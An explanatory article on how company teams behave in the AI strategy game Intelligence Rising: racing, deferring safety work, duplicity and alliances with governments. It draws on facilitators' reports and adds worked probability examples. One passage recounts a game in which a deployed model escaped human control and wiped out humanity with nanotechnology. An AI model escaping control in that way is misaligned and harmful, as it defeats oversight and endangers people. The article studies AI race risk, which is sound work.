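# How Company Players Behave in the AI Strategy Game Intelligence Rising

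## The game and the role of its company teams

Intelligence Rising is a role-play game about the road to very advanced AI. Teams of players act as governments and AI companies, and a facilitator decides what their moves lead to and narrates the events that follow. Each company team plays one AI developer, such as Alphabet, Microsoft, Tencent or Baidu. People who have run the game for years report that company teams tend to race each other. The teams also ally with governments, stress safety when talking to them but often put off safety work, and occasionally coordinate with one another. Most of this comes from one source, *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), called the facilitator study here, in which three facilitators look back on 43 games. The teams' behaviour depends a good deal on what the rules allow and reward,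 so the reported patterns are hard to understand without knowing the rules.

### From free-form role-play to the online game

In July 2017, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, tried out a first role-play about AI strategy with Shahar Avin, who was visiting from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. The exercise had three players and "did not end well", according to *Intelligence Rising*, CSER's page about the game.

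Over the next two years Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher kept revising the exercise, which then had almost no rules. Players usually picked their own roles and could attempt anything they had the time and imagination for. The facilitator decided what happened, sometimes using a random number generator, so the story depended heavily on that person's view of how AI and politics work. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) describe asking players to be realistic without being too cautious. As a rule of thumb, one action in ten should be something the player thinks is only 10% likely.

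Companies were common in these free-form games, but not every game had them. Players took corporate roles in fields from advertising and e-commerce to robotics and weapons. One game in Cambridge had only three players, who played the presidents of the United States, China and the EU. It ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1% and China preparing for a small city on Mars. By then there was also an artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI with abilities as broad as a person's), and insiders' confidence that it was safe ranged from 25% to 75%.

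The company team became a permanent part of the game in late summer 2019, when a wider group of collaborators met in Oxford for five days and wrote the first structured version. It had two governments, the United States and China, and two companies, Alphabet and Tencent. Each government had a president and a defence chief, and each company had a CEO and a head of its AI lab. The designers wanted to see how a company weighs risky basic research, which might lead to transformative capabilities, against products that bring in money sooner, and how willing a state is to "pick up the tab" for harm that its corporate champions cause. They soon ran into a practical difficulty, because most players, Avin and colleagues note, have some idea what a US president cares about and can do, but far fewer know this about a tech CEO or the head of an AI lab. A facilitator can explain some of this during play,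 but a company player may start out knowing rather little about the job.

A second design workshop followed in February 2020. Because of the pandemic, the team began testing an online version that April, and the facilitator study is based on this version. Players met on Discord, a chat and voice platform, and tracked the state of the game in Google Slides. The designers also simplified the technology chart, wrote formal conditions for winning and losing, and added a set of ready-made problems that AI products could cause. When in-person games resumed in 2022, players brought laptops or phones and used the same digital materials. The facilitators found in-person players more engaged and inventive than those on video calls, but saw no direct effect on the storylines. Small changes continued, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues report no significant change to the core rules over the period they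 cover.

### What a company team has and what it can win

Each team, whether a company or a government, has four running scores. The slides that introduce players to a game with the United States, China, Tencent and Alphabet, Intelligence Rising's *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, explain what each one is for:

- Hard power is for militarised action against other teams.
- Soft power is for shaping public narratives, attracting talent, influencing world events and developing legislation.
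- Cyber power is for hacking other teams, or for defending against their hacking.
- Budget is for hiring, for strengthening the other powers and for buying a position on the world stage.

A team also has a stock of researchers, called AI talent. Every turn, it must assign each researcher to either basic research or building products and capabilities, a decision called AI R&D allocation. In the structured game of 2019, the facilitator rolled one die for each unit of talent on a project, so concentrating researchers on one project improved its odds and worsened the odds of the others. According to the slides, a 5 or 6 on a six-sided die counts as a success.

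Research follows a technology tree, a fixed chart showing which AI advances must come before others. In the online version, the tree has two lanes, one for language and modelling the world, and one for reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error, in increasingly complex environments. Each lane has four levels, and basic research at the fourth opens the way to radically transformative AI (RTAI), the most advanced AI in the game. CSER defines RTAI as AI that could bring practically irreversible change, broad enough to affect most important aspects of life and extreme enough to change how people measure human progress. The facilitators compare its effects with those of the agricultural and industrial revolutions. RTAI can be either AGI, which in the game means a single system that pursues its own goals, or Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), researcher Eric Drexler's idea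 of many specialised AI services that together do what a general system would.

Lower levels also bring rewards, as three sample cards from the first level of the language lane show. A paper on a general language model gives its team one more unit of talent, a product that continues a user's text adds one point of budget, and a capability for automated propaganda adds one point of soft power. Research therefore adds to the resources a team needs for more research, and a company that gets ahead early can use those gains to stay ahead.

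The online version has a set of predefined concerns, which are negative consequences of particular AI applications, and players can act to reduce them. The game is designed so that companies' progress generates most of the concerns and governments have to deal with most of them. All teams also share one measure of how well the world is holding together, called global stability. Its forerunner in the 2019 version was "world chaos", a single number for the harmful side effects of AI, including the possibility that excitement about AI would distract governments from inequality or climate change.

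A team wins if one of its four scores is 3 higher than the next highest and stays there for a full turn, or if it safely develops AGI or CAIS. So a company could in principle win by getting very rich, without ever building RTAI. All the teams, including both governments, lose if global stability falls to 0 or if any team, company or government, develops a transformative technology with insufficient safety measures.

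When a team deploys RTAI, a dice roll called the safety check decides whether the system is safe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give the degree of safety of an advanced system as an example of something that different facilitators resolved differently. Teams can put resources into safety research, but this is not obvious to a new player, because the introductory slides tell teams to put their researchers on technologies, products and capabilities, and do not mention safety as an option. In a later game in Paris, which a reporter followed for TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, the moderator pointed out partway through that nobody had spent anything on safety research that turn, with human-level systems already within reach. One team eventually deployed a model without being sure that it was safe. The model escaped human control and wiped out humanity with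 novel nanotechnology, which ended the game for everyone.

### One turn for a company team

Each turn represents two years, and CSER says a whole game commonly covers ten to fourteen. A round takes about half an hour to play, and a session lasts about four hours, including the introduction and closing discussion.

The turn opens with negotiation, in which teams make offers and threats and look for partners. Each team then withdraws to choose two policy actions. These are freely worded moves that can be almost anything, such as a commercial deal, a hiring drive, a lobbying campaign, a cyber operation or, for a government, a law. The limit of two is meant to make attention scarce. A company that uses one action to seek the US government's support and the other to poach researchers has no action left for a safety agreement with its competitors, even if its players want one.

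Teams can reach several kinds of arrangement this way. A company and a government can form a public-private partnership, a joint project in which the government does not fully take over the company. Teams can also sign treaties, for which facilitators have an optional rule called the defection check, where each party secretly says whether it is complying. A government may go further and try to nationalise a company. The facilitator largely decides the outcome, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention nationalisation as another point on which facilitators differed.

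Alongside its policy actions, the team decides how to allocate its AI R&D. The choice can be hard because the list of possible projects grows quickly as new technologies become available. Avin and colleagues saw players respond by choosing at random, taking the first target that looked good enough, or pursuing a single distant technology. They acknowledge that this is partly an artefact of the game, but suspect that real developers would face something similar if AI began to speed up AI research. Other players bypassed the system by proposing new products or organisations that were not on any card.

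A team may keep its policy actions or its research secret, although according to the slides at least one of its two policy actions must be public. All teams commit to their moves before they know what the others have chosen. The facilitator then resolves all the moves together, using the teams' scores, the dice and a fair amount of judgement. The facilitator privately tells each team the results of its secret moves and announces the other results in the world update, an account of what has happened that sets the starting point for the next turn.

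In an invented example, an Alphabet team of two players starts the third turn with six units of AI talent, a healthy budget and little cyber power. During the negotiation, the CEO offers the US team early access to Alphabet's models in return for a promise of no new regulation. The US players like the offer but promise nothing. Meanwhile, the head of the AI lab asks Tencent about a shared safety standard, and the two agree to talk again next turn.

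Back on their own, the two players want a hiring drive, a lobbying campaign and better defences against hackers. They can have only two of these, so they drop the lobbying. They announce the hiring drive, which costs budget, and keep the new defences secret. They assign four researchers to the next level of the language lane and two to a product that would bring in money. They assign nobody to safety this turn because RTAI still looks a long way off.

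Meanwhile, Tencent has secretly ordered a break-in at Alphabet's lab, and the US team has used an action on a law about AI in election campaigns, which the Alphabet players might have prevented if they had kept their lobbying campaign. The facilitator rolls the dice, and Alphabet's language research succeeds but its product fails. The facilitator tells the Alphabet team in a private message that its new defences held. In the world update, everyone hears that Alphabet has published a much stronger language model and hired a group of well-known researchers, that the election law has passed, that automated propaganda is spreading, and that global stability has slipped. Alphabet enters the fourth turn with more talent, less money and a regulation it did not plan for. It has two policy actions, and must now weigh using one for its safety conversation with Tencent against responding to these changes.

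In the endgame, the last turn or two, one or more teams are close to RTAI, and the same choices carry much higher stakes. If a company delays deployment another turn to work on safety, a rival may deploy first.

### The two published analyses

The two published analyses of the game cover different stages of its history. The earlier one, a February 2020 conference paper by Avin and colleagues, draws on more than 30 events with between 3 and 70 participants. Avin and colleagues found it hard to identify patterns across these events because most were free-form. They began to see some patterns in the structured game, but they had played it only a few times and called their results preliminary.

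The facilitator study covers 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024, either in the online version or in person with its materials. It appeared as a preprint in October 2024 and in the journal *Futures* in February 2025. The three facilitators, Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher, recorded their observations and sorted them with a fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had not run any of the games. The four grouped the facilitators' answers to a question about storylines, strategies and player behaviour that recurred across games into twelve clusters, numbered #1 to #12. Cluster #8, for instance, includes the observation that government policies in the game are more often reactive than proactive.

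Other games have been played besides those 43. In 2022 a charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, took over running the game under Avin's lead, and it has since trained more facilitators. The charity's *Annual Report and Unaudited Financial Statements* (2024) gives a total of about 50 games by April 2024. There were more than 30 early free-form events, so that total almost certainly leaves some of them out. The charity was then also preparing a paper on whether the game changes players' attitudes, knowledge and behaviour, which is a separate question from how they behave during it.

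The facilitator study also excludes all games that used the "policy tree", which the designers introduced in 2023 and considered a significant change. The tree builds recent research on how to govern frontier AI into the rules, much as the technology tree does for research on AI itself. The companies have changed as well. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (March 2025) describes a typical game as having four teams, with governments such as China and the United States facing companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, and Google or another tech company joining if there are enough players. OpenAI and DeepSeek are younger and much smaller than Alphabet or Tencent, and depend almost entirely on AI. A team playing one of them may well see its interests differently from a team playing a conglomerate that can fall back on a search engine or a messaging app.

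## Racing between company teams

Company teams in Intelligence Rising usually try to get ahead of each other from the first turn. In cluster #3a of the facilitator study, Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that when the teams make all their research public, a race to advance their technologies as quickly as possible "almost always" develops between them.

People who repeat the finding tend to leave out the condition that all research is public. Axios, for instance, quoted a line from the 2024 preprint that a race "generally emerges between tech firms", which doesn't mention public research. The condition matters because teams can keep their research secret and often have good reasons to. The cluster doesn't include a count of the games in which all research was public, so "almost always" applies to an unknown share of the 43 games.

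Publicity probably matters because it keeps pressure on the leader and helps rivals catch up. If all research is public, every team learns from the world update how far its rivals have got, so a company that is behind knows exactly what it has to match. A published breakthrough can also open the next step to everyone. In one of the facilitators' examples, several companies put much of their research capacity into RTAI after a single breakthrough became public.

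A much simpler experiment, reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), suggests that this pressure can arise without governments, dice or a facilitator. Participants played in pairs as rival companies and chose in each round whether to develop their technology safely or unsafely. Games lasted at least five rounds and ten on average. Both players saw the same information, and the one who had made the most development steps by the end achieved "technological supremacy". Falling behind pushed players towards unsafe development.

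### How a race builds

In Intelligence Rising, a race between companies usually starts with recruitment. Company teams often use their policy actions to hire researchers or poach them from competitors. They then favour projects that increase their research capacity, either directly or by making the company more attractive to recruits. With the extra capacity, they compete to be first to the next promising advance, which may bring in more researchers.

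Poaching talent from a rival helps a team more than hiring it from outside. If Alphabet and Microsoft each have six units of AI talent, Microsoft would lead seven to six after hiring one unit from outside, but seven to five after poaching one from Alphabet. Alphabet can use one of its next two policy actions to win the researchers back, but that leaves only one for everything else.

The 2019 rule of one die per unit of talent allows a rough estimate of how much a seven-to-five lead helps. If a single 5 or 6 completes a project, five dice succeed 87% of the time and seven dice 94%. This advantage is small, but it grows with harder projects. The table adds two harder versions, both assumed for illustration.

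| What the project needs | Five dice | Seven dice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one die showing 5 or 6 | 87% | 94% |
| At least one die showing 6 | 60% | 72% |
| At least two dice showing 5 or 6 | 54% | 74% |

The advantage also grows over several turns. Even on the easiest version, a team that rolls five dice every turn has a 57% chance of succeeding four times in a row, while a team that rolls seven has a 79% chance. There are four levels to climb and only four to six rounds in a game, according to Intelligence Rising's introductory slides, so one or two failures can decide which team reaches the top first. The real gap would probably be wider, because some advances bring extra talent and the leader would soon be rolling eight or nine dice.

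A larger team can also work on two projects at once. Microsoft could put five units on the next level of the tree, matching Alphabet's whole effort, and still have two left for a product. Two dice have a 56% chance of at least one success. Income from the product could pay for the next hiring drive.

The designers had DeepMind, Alphabet's AI lab, in mind. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recall that in 2019 a critical mass of talented researchers there was producing breakthroughs that attracted others. They accept that the later rise of OpenAI and Anthropic counts against a pure winner-takes-all view, but they still think that, other things being equal, the best researchers prefer to work together at the labs making the most exciting advances.

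### Hoarding talent, data and computing power

Governments want these resources too. According to Cluster #11, players in general focus heavily on acquiring AI talent or research capacity. In the version of the game the facilitators ran, research capacity stands for researchers, data and computing power together. In the cluster's examples, Alphabet opens research hubs in Europe and Africa, and Tencent pays for university scholarships and recruits through its popular video games. The US government offers more visas to AI researchers, while China invests in making its own chips.

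Company teams have a good reason to hoard research capacity. In the early free-form games, the designers tried other kinds of teams and found that those with neither advanced AI research nor the authority to govern it could do very little and rarely changed the outcome. A company team's influence therefore depends on its research capacity. By the later turns, companies can have at least as much research capacity as a government, and as much cash available to spend on it.

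Computing power became a source of conflict in most games, and the designers eventually added a separate mechanism for it at a participant's request. In around a third of the most recent games, it was the main reason for China's actions towards Taiwan, where the Chinese military seized the chipmaker TSMC's factories by force. These seizures set US and other Western companies back a long way, and sometimes helped China if it could get the factories running again. According to cluster #12, chip supply disruptions tend to slow AI progress rather than stop it, and they add instability and mistrust.

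### Carrying on when the value is unclear

Avin and colleagues found in 2020 that, in almost all games of the first structured version, players put all the resources they could into pursuing more advanced technologies and capabilities. They did so even when the value of an advance was unclear or earlier advances had turned out to be risky or destabilising.

This finding is in some ways weaker than the one about racing, because it comes from a small number of games and concerns all players, not only those in company teams. But it is useful because it predates the online version, which introduced formal conditions for winning. Players were pursuing the most advanced technology before the game officially rewarded them for reaching it.

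Other features of the 2019 version could still have encouraged company teams to race. A chart full of technologies to unlock makes continuing to develop them the obvious choice. The designers also made talent scarce to explore competition over it. They wanted companies to race ahead of governments that failed to act early, which makes it harder to tell how much of the racing comes from the players.

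### Companies on their own

A race between company teams can run with or without government backing. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that races strictly between companies develop especially when governments give companies broad freedom and ignore the risks. In most games, though, governments compete with each other through the companies, for example by funding them or buying their services. In a large minority of games, governments race each other directly. They often take over a company first because the companies are ahead in research.

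When the US and Chinese governments are both mostly uninvolved, US and other Western companies have a better chance of reaching RTAI well before their Chinese rivals. When only the Chinese government gets involved, the race can be closer, but China and its company still have to overcome the US companies' advantage in talent.

Company-only races often leave safety concerns unaddressed, and they sometimes provoke a violent response from China and a rapid fall in global stability. The facilitators saw this response more often when the race had narrowed to two US companies that ignored or minimised safety. The Chinese players then have no company of their own close to the lead, and may have good reason to fear whatever the winner deploys.

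A race can also change from one kind to another partway through. The US team faces an election every two turns, decided by a dice roll adjusted for events in the game, and a new president may drop their predecessor's approach to the companies. Gruetzemacher told Axios that the race tends to change a lot when a different party takes over in Washington. An Alphabet team could therefore plan on being left alone for four years and then find that the new government wants a partnership, or the reverse.

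### What secrecy changes

Secrecy may not prevent a race, even given the condition in cluster #3a. Players who can't see a rival's progress may assume that it is further behind than it is and slow down, or assume the worst and speed up. The facilitators' observations don't establish which response is more common, but they show that secrecy changes what a company needs to win.

Research capacity is the main advantage in a public race. When research is secret, a team's success often depends on whether it can hack its rivals or keep them out, according to cluster #1. In one example, the US government, with help from Microsoft, launches a cyber operation against Tencent's secret project to build and deploy RTAI. Tencent could lose the project because it had neglected its cyber power, even if it had the best researchers in the game.

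Teams use cyber operations from early in the game to steal intellectual property or sabotage research. Governments do this more than companies, though it is common among companies too. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call it "surprisingly common" for one alliance to lead in AI research by the late game while another leads in cyber power. The second alliance can then steal what the first has built. Companies and governments sometimes anticipate this and use an action to pool their defences, but the attack may still succeed because the outcome depends on dice rolls.

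If the theft happens while the facilitator is resolving the last turn, a company that seemed comfortably ahead now has an equal. This sometimes leads to more attacks and sometimes to negotiations between the two sides. Sometimes nobody reacts, and both sides deploy.

### When several teams finish together

In cluster #2, which the facilitators titled "Winners take all rather than winner takes all", more than one team often reaches RTAI on the final turn. This can happen through late theft or through public research, since a single published breakthrough can bring several companies within reach of RTAI in the same turn. The facilitator may also introduce such a breakthrough as an independent discovery made elsewhere in the world.

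Each team that deploys makes its own safety check, and if any system is unsafe, the story ends badly for everyone. When several teams deploy, the danger is therefore much greater than it may look to any one of them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each system has an independent 70% chance of being safe. The chance of a good ending is then 70% with one deployment, 49% with two (0.7 × 0.7), and 34% with three, even though no team has been more careless than the others.

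To keep the overall chance of safety at 70%, two systems would each need about an 84% chance of being safe, and three would each need about 89%. So the more companies reach the end together, the more safety work each needs to have done.

This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that each system's safety is independent of the others'. If two companies had used the same safety methods, their systems might tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, the chance that both were safe would stay at 70%. The separate dice rolls leave out this correlation unless the facilitator allows for it. Real systems would probably fall between full independence and full correlation, since rival companies read much of the same research but build and test their own models.

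The rules also give a company that is slightly behind a reason to deploy anyway. Suppose Alphabet is about to deploy a system with a 70% chance of being safe, and Tencent could deploy an equally safe one in the same turn. If Tencent holds back, the chance of a good ending is 70%, but Alphabet is the winner. If Tencent deploys too, the chance of a good ending drops to 49%, but both companies meet the condition for winning in that ending.

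Players who care only about their own team's victory will deploy, because holding back gives them nothing. Players who think a safe win for Alphabet is at least 70% as good as a win for themselves should hold back. That doesn't take very much goodwill, especially when the alternative may be the end of humanity. But the Tencent players have to commit to their move before they know what Alphabet will do. If they hold back and Alphabet doesn't deploy either, they have given up a 70% chance of winning outright, and another team may win on the next turn.

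## Putting off safety work to gain speed

Company teams in a race have few researchers to spare and often assign none to safety. In the preprint of the facilitator study, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) write that companies emphasise safety to governments but often give it low priority internally. According to clusters #3b and #3c of the published version, company teams spend "a decent amount of time" convincing governments, including the rival country's, that AI and AI safety are important. Those trying to reach RTAI in the endgame then either ignore safety until the very end or try to get governments to share the cost.

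### From talk to last-minute work

Some projects in the technology tree are safety technologies, which compete with capabilities and products for a company's researchers. Players mostly talk about safety in the negotiation phase, where talking uses up no researchers or policy actions. An Alphabet team can therefore warn the US and Chinese players about unsafe AI every turn while all its researchers work on capabilities.

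Besides talking about safety, some companies in the examples for #3b assign researchers to safety projects, sometimes in coordination with each other, or set up a joint organisation with a government to do safety research. But in the endgame, according to #3c, companies pursuing RTAI put most of their research capacity into basic research unrelated to safety, because this unlocks the next advance sooner. As they get close to RTAI and prepare to deploy it, they hastily move researchers to whichever safety technologies are still missing and encourage other teams to do the same.

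Not every company puts off safety work to gain speed. A team that has dropped out of the race has less reason to, and Tencent sometimes works on safety because the Chinese government players direct it to.

Some company players may also neglect safety early on simply because they aren't thinking about it yet, rather than to gain speed. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that players tended to spend the opening turns worrying about data privacy, disinformation and algorithmic bias, and did so most of all before ChatGPT came out. Their attention usually moved to catastrophic risks later.

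The dice give a rough idea of how much early safety work would slow a company down. Suppose a company has six researchers, each worth one die, and moves one of them to safety. If its main project needs a single 5 or 6, the chance of success falls from 91% to 87%. If the project needs two such rolls, the chance falls from 65% to 54%. A company that expects a close race may not want to accept the larger drop every turn.

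Leaving safety to the end is also inefficient. Suppose three safety technologies are missing and each needs one roll of 5 or 6. A company that rolls six dice in the last turn, two for each technology, has a 17% chance of completing all three. If it had instead rolled one die per turn over the six turns of a long game, moving on to the next technology after each success, its chance would have been 32%. Both approaches use six dice, but in a last-minute rush some are wasted on technologies that another die has already completed.

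The facilitators give several reasons why a company that puts off safety work may not be able to use other teams' safety research instead. The other team may have kept its research secret, because publishing it could reveal something about how to build more capable systems. Even when the research is public, a company may not have paid attention to it, may lack the technical capacity to use it, or may not have time to adapt it to a system it wasn't designed for. The facilitators conclude that teams can't leave coordination on safety research until the last moment.

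Government players asked to pay for safety work may have other priorities. Gruetzemacher told Axios that safety can sometimes still get priority if it is part of a broad definition of national security. This suggests that a company asking for help with safety may do better to argue from national security than from responsible development.

### Why both companies rush

An invented example shows how two companies can both neglect safety even though both would be better off if neither did. Alphabet and Tencent are racing to build RTAI first. Each can work carefully, which gives its system a 90% chance of being safe, or rush, which gives it a 60% chance. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one rushes, it has an 80% chance.

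A company's chance of winning safely is its chance of finishing first multiplied by the chance that its system is safe. If both companies are careful, each has a 45% chance of winning safely (0.5 × 0.9).

| What the companies do | Alphabet wins safely | Tencent wins safely | Safe ending overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 45% | 45% | 90% |
| Alphabet rushes, Tencent is careful | 48% | 18% | 66% |
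| Both rush | 30% | 30% | 60% |

Alphabet and Tencent face a prisoner's dilemma. Alphabet does better by rushing whatever Tencent does, with 48% rather than 45% if Tencent is careful and 30% rather than 18% if Tencent rushes. The same is true for Tencent, so both rush and end up with 30%, when they could each have had 45% if both had been careful.

In this example, rushing gains a company three percentage points against a careful rival and twelve against a rival that is also rushing. The pressure to rush therefore comes mostly from the fear of being left behind, and less from the hope of overtaking a careful rival.

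The result also depends on how much speed a company gains by rushing. If a rusher beat a careful rival only 70% of the time, its chance of winning safely would be 42%, less than the 45% it would get by being careful too. Rushing would still be the better response to a rival that rushes, but if two companies trusted each other to be careful, neither would have a reason to rush. With these safety figures, rushing is better whatever the rival does if a rusher wins more than 75% of the time, and being careful is better whatever the rival does if a rusher wins less than about 67% of the time. In between, each company does best to do what it expects the other to do.

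Players don't know these odds in a real game. They have to guess how much faster they will be without safety work, and how much that work will help in the safety check. A team that overestimates what it gains by rushing could enter a race without good reason.

The example also assumes that a company cares only about its own victory, so Alphabet is equally unhappy whether Tencent wins safely or Tencent's system wipes out humanity. This doesn't fit the rules very well, since an unsafe system makes every team lose. Intelligence Rising's introductory slides have no guidance on how to compare that outcome with another team's safe victory, but most people would presumably prefer the safe victory.

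If Alphabet's players think a safe win for Tencent is even a ninth as good as winning themselves, they no longer gain by rushing against a careful Tencent. But when they expect Tencent to rush, being careful is better for them only if they think its safe win is at least two thirds as good as their own. Players who care moderately about humanity's survival could therefore still rush because they don't trust their rival. Secret research makes this more likely, since a company can't easily check how much safety work its rival is doing.

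The other important assumption is that only one company can win. In practice, several teams often finish together, and one unsafe system spoils the ending for all of them. Suppose Alphabet and Tencent are sure to finish together whether or not they rush, and that their systems' safety is independent. Each then has an 81% chance of winning safely if both are careful (0.9 × 0.9), 54% if one rushes, and 36% if both do. Neither company gains by rushing, because it can't get ahead and only makes a bad ending more likely. Real games probably fall between the single-winner case and this one, since a company that works too slowly may not reach RTAI by the final turn.

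### Is it duplicity?

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report in cluster #1d that teams are duplicitous in most games. Most teams use underhanded tactics in their private actions while publicly pretending to act ethically and criticising others' unethical behaviour. Companies frequently cut corners on AI safety in the endgame because of the race. The facilitators call this hypocritical, given how much time the companies spend convincing everyone else that safety is important.

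A company can sincerely argue for safety and still neglect it, though hypocrisy is also a possible explanation. In the two-company example, Alphabet would much rather have both companies be careful than have both rush. It therefore has good reason to ask governments for a rule that also binds Tencent, and to rush until there is one. The wording of #3c gives this reading some support, because it describes companies as trying to avoid paying for safety "unilaterally", rather than to avoid paying for it at all.

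The charge of duplicity is more convincing when a company secretly breaks a promise. In the facilitators' example, Microsoft signs a treaty not to advance the most capable AI until all the safety research is complete, then keeps advancing it in secret. A wish for rules that bind everyone can't explain this, since Microsoft already has such a rule and is breaking it. Rigorous audits of AI labs might catch this kind of cheating, but players rarely make them a priority.

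The facilitators say that duplicity is to be expected in a zero-sum game, where any gain for one side is an equal loss for another. They add that Intelligence Rising is only implicitly zero-sum. Every team can lose at once, so the teams have at least one shared interest. The facilitators' explanation therefore holds only if players largely ignore that interest and treat a rival's victory as about as bad as a catastrophe.

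Getting governments to pay for safety could help even if the companies' motives are selfish. Suppose publicly funded research raised the safety of a rushed system from 60% to 75% and left careful work at 90%. If both companies rushed, the chance of a safe ending would rise by the same amount. However, a company that rushed against a careful rival would have a 60% chance of winning safely, up from 48%, so it would have an even stronger reason to rush.

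Gruetzemacher and colleagues accept that some teams may benefit from others' safety research without contributing their share, but they still think it's important for some teams to fund research that everyone can use. In this example they would be right, since the race is still safer with the subsidy than without it.

### No team delayed deployment

In almost all games, when a team was about to deploy RTAI, the facilitator explicitly offered it the choice of waiting. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that no team in the games they observed delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, even though many players already knew about the risks of advanced AI and had discussed them during the game.

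This is stronger evidence than the general pattern of neglecting safety, because even a company team that overlooks safety research early on can't easily overlook an option the facilitator has just described. The facilitators say that players generally portray companies as less responsible about safety than either the US or the Chinese government, particularly in the endgame, but no team that deployed waited, including the governments.

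Some of these teams may not have been reckless. Players in the Chinese government team tend to prioritise safety, and when China wins the race, the teams have often already reduced the safety risks as much as possible, so they have little reason to wait. The finding counts such a team together with one that deploys without knowing whether its system is safe, as happened in the Paris game that TIME described. A count of zero is also weaker evidence if few teams had serious doubts about their system, and the facilitators don't say how many did.

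For a team with such doubts, whether to deploy or wait depends on how close its rivals are. Suppose Alphabet's system has a 60% chance of being safe, and one more turn of work would raise this to 90%. If Alphabet cares only about winning, it should wait as long as the chance of a rival deploying first is below one third. For example, if that chance is 20%, waiting gives Alphabet a 72% chance of winning safely (0.8 × 0.9), compared with 60% if it deploys now. A team that also wants to avoid a catastrophe should accept a somewhat higher risk of being overtaken.

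So even a fairly selfish team should sometimes wait if it has a comfortable lead. It's a little surprising that none did, but there are possible reasons. Leads in the game are often insecure, because a rival can steal the leader's research or attack to stop it from deploying. A team may also believe that the game will end before its next turn. And players who have spent four hours trying to build something may want to see what happens when they switch it on.

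### Safety champions and pauses

Two other observations in the facilitator study seem to conflict with the absence of delays. In almost every game, at least one actor champions AI safety, sometimes starting midway through as players begin to recognise the risks. When players pause AI development before reaching AGI or CAIS, the outcome is frequently better. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say such caution, though "perhaps less realistic", has often prevented a catastrophe in their games.

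The champion can be a team other than the one that deploys, such as a government with no RTAI project of its own or a company that has fallen behind and would benefit if the leader slowed down. The facilitators suggest that a champion may reflect a player's personal views or may be a cynical attempt to gain soft power. They think champions are often crucial to making deployment safer but don't guarantee a good ending. For instance, a champion can persuade others to fund safety research and still fail to persuade the team that makes the final decision.

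Players could reasonably agree to a pause but refuse to delay deployment. When they pause before AGI or CAIS, nobody has a finished system yet, and everyone may still have time to catch up on safety. If several teams pause together, none has to give up its position in the race. A team that delays deployment already has the most valuable technology in the game, and only that team loses by waiting.

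A successful pause could even help explain why nobody delayed later. A pause is meant to allow time for thorough checks. If the checks go well, the team that eventually deploys may have no imminent safety concern left and so no reason to wait. The game would then count as having a pause, a safety champion and no delay.

This explanation is consistent with all three findings, but the facilitators don't provide enough detail to confirm it. They don't report how many games included a pause, how long the pauses lasted, or whether companies or governments proposed them. Pauses were probably uncommon, because only a few games had any agreement to slow down or jointly develop RTAI. It's also unclear how the facilitators would classify a team that was one step from RTAI and spent a turn on safety before taking that step. The team has in practice postponed deployment, but it may never have reached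 the point where the facilitator would ask whether it wanted to deploy or wait.

The better outcomes after a pause may also have other causes. Players who agree to pause probably trust each other more than most and may already have done more safety work, so their games might have gone better than average anyway. Separating the effect of pausing from the effect of having cooperative players would require comparing similar groups with and without a pause, which the facilitators did not do.

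## Company alliances with governments

Company teams in Intelligence Rising usually end up allied with a government, mostly that of their own country. In cluster #5, Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe US companies allying with the US government, or sometimes another Western one, while Tencent or Baidu works closely with the Chinese government. The rules don't require this, since every team starts out separate and can negotiate with any other. In earlier versions of the game, Avin and colleagues saw stable alliances between a government and a company from the same country, between governments, and between the heads of different AI labs. By the time of the 43 games, alliances between companies and governments from the same country had become the norm.

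### Who courts whom

In the facilitators' example, the US government team spends the early turns trying to persuade the US companies to join forces with it, or at least to agree on a joint strategy. An alliance is useful to a government that wants advanced AI because the companies are ahead in research, and it would otherwise have to build up its own lab.

Companies approach governments too, but usually for something else. Besides help with the cost of safety work, they want resources and favourable regulation.

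By the middle of the game, some of these talks have produced joint organisations, such as a safety collaboration among US companies or a public-private partnership to develop new capabilities. Players propose these organisations as policy actions, and the facilitator decides what form they take. Two teams may merge, or the facilitator may create a new team or an organisation that no player controls. Late in the game, China often nationalises its company, while US companies tend to join a partnership. In one example, the US government takes a majority stake in Microsoft's AI division.

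A bloc appeals to players partly because its two teams have four policy actions per turn between them. If they plan together, China can use its two for cyber power while Tencent uses its two for hiring. Alphabet and the US government also have four, but they waste two if Alphabet uses one to lobby against a law that the government is using one to pass.

### Chinese teams that play as one

China and its company need almost no persuading to ally. According to cluster #5a, they effectively act as a single player. The two teams spend most of their turns at the same table, planning their actions together. They do this without being told to, even though the facilitator has introduced them as separate teams.

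Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that the Chinese company's players are typically inclined to support the state when asked, so nationalisation is "implicit to some degree" from the start. The state has influence over the company's research long before any formal takeover. For instance, it can have Tencent assign researchers to safety without giving anything in return.

Alliances may also be easier for the Chinese players because the game has only one Chinese company, while larger games can have two US ones. If Alphabet and Microsoft are both playing, the US government has to deal with two companies that are racing each other, and a deal with one may push the other away.

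Players' ideas about China presumably matter as well, since most of them come from Europe or North America.

### US companies that bargain

US companies usually want something in return for cooperating with the government, such as favourable regulation. They can hold out for it later in the game, when their research capacity and cash rival the government's and the government may be the side that needs the alliance more.

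The facilitators saw US companies act behind their government's back much more often than Chinese companies secretly broke commitments to theirs. This fits how each bloc makes decisions. Tencent's players choose their moves with help from the rest of their bloc, so those moves are hard to hide. Alphabet's players make their final decisions away from the US team and can keep their research allocation secret.

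Tencent's players may also have less to gain from deceiving the Chinese government if they expect to share in its victory. Alphabet's players are more likely to see the US government as a useful partner, but one that might regulate them next turn or change its whole approach after an election.

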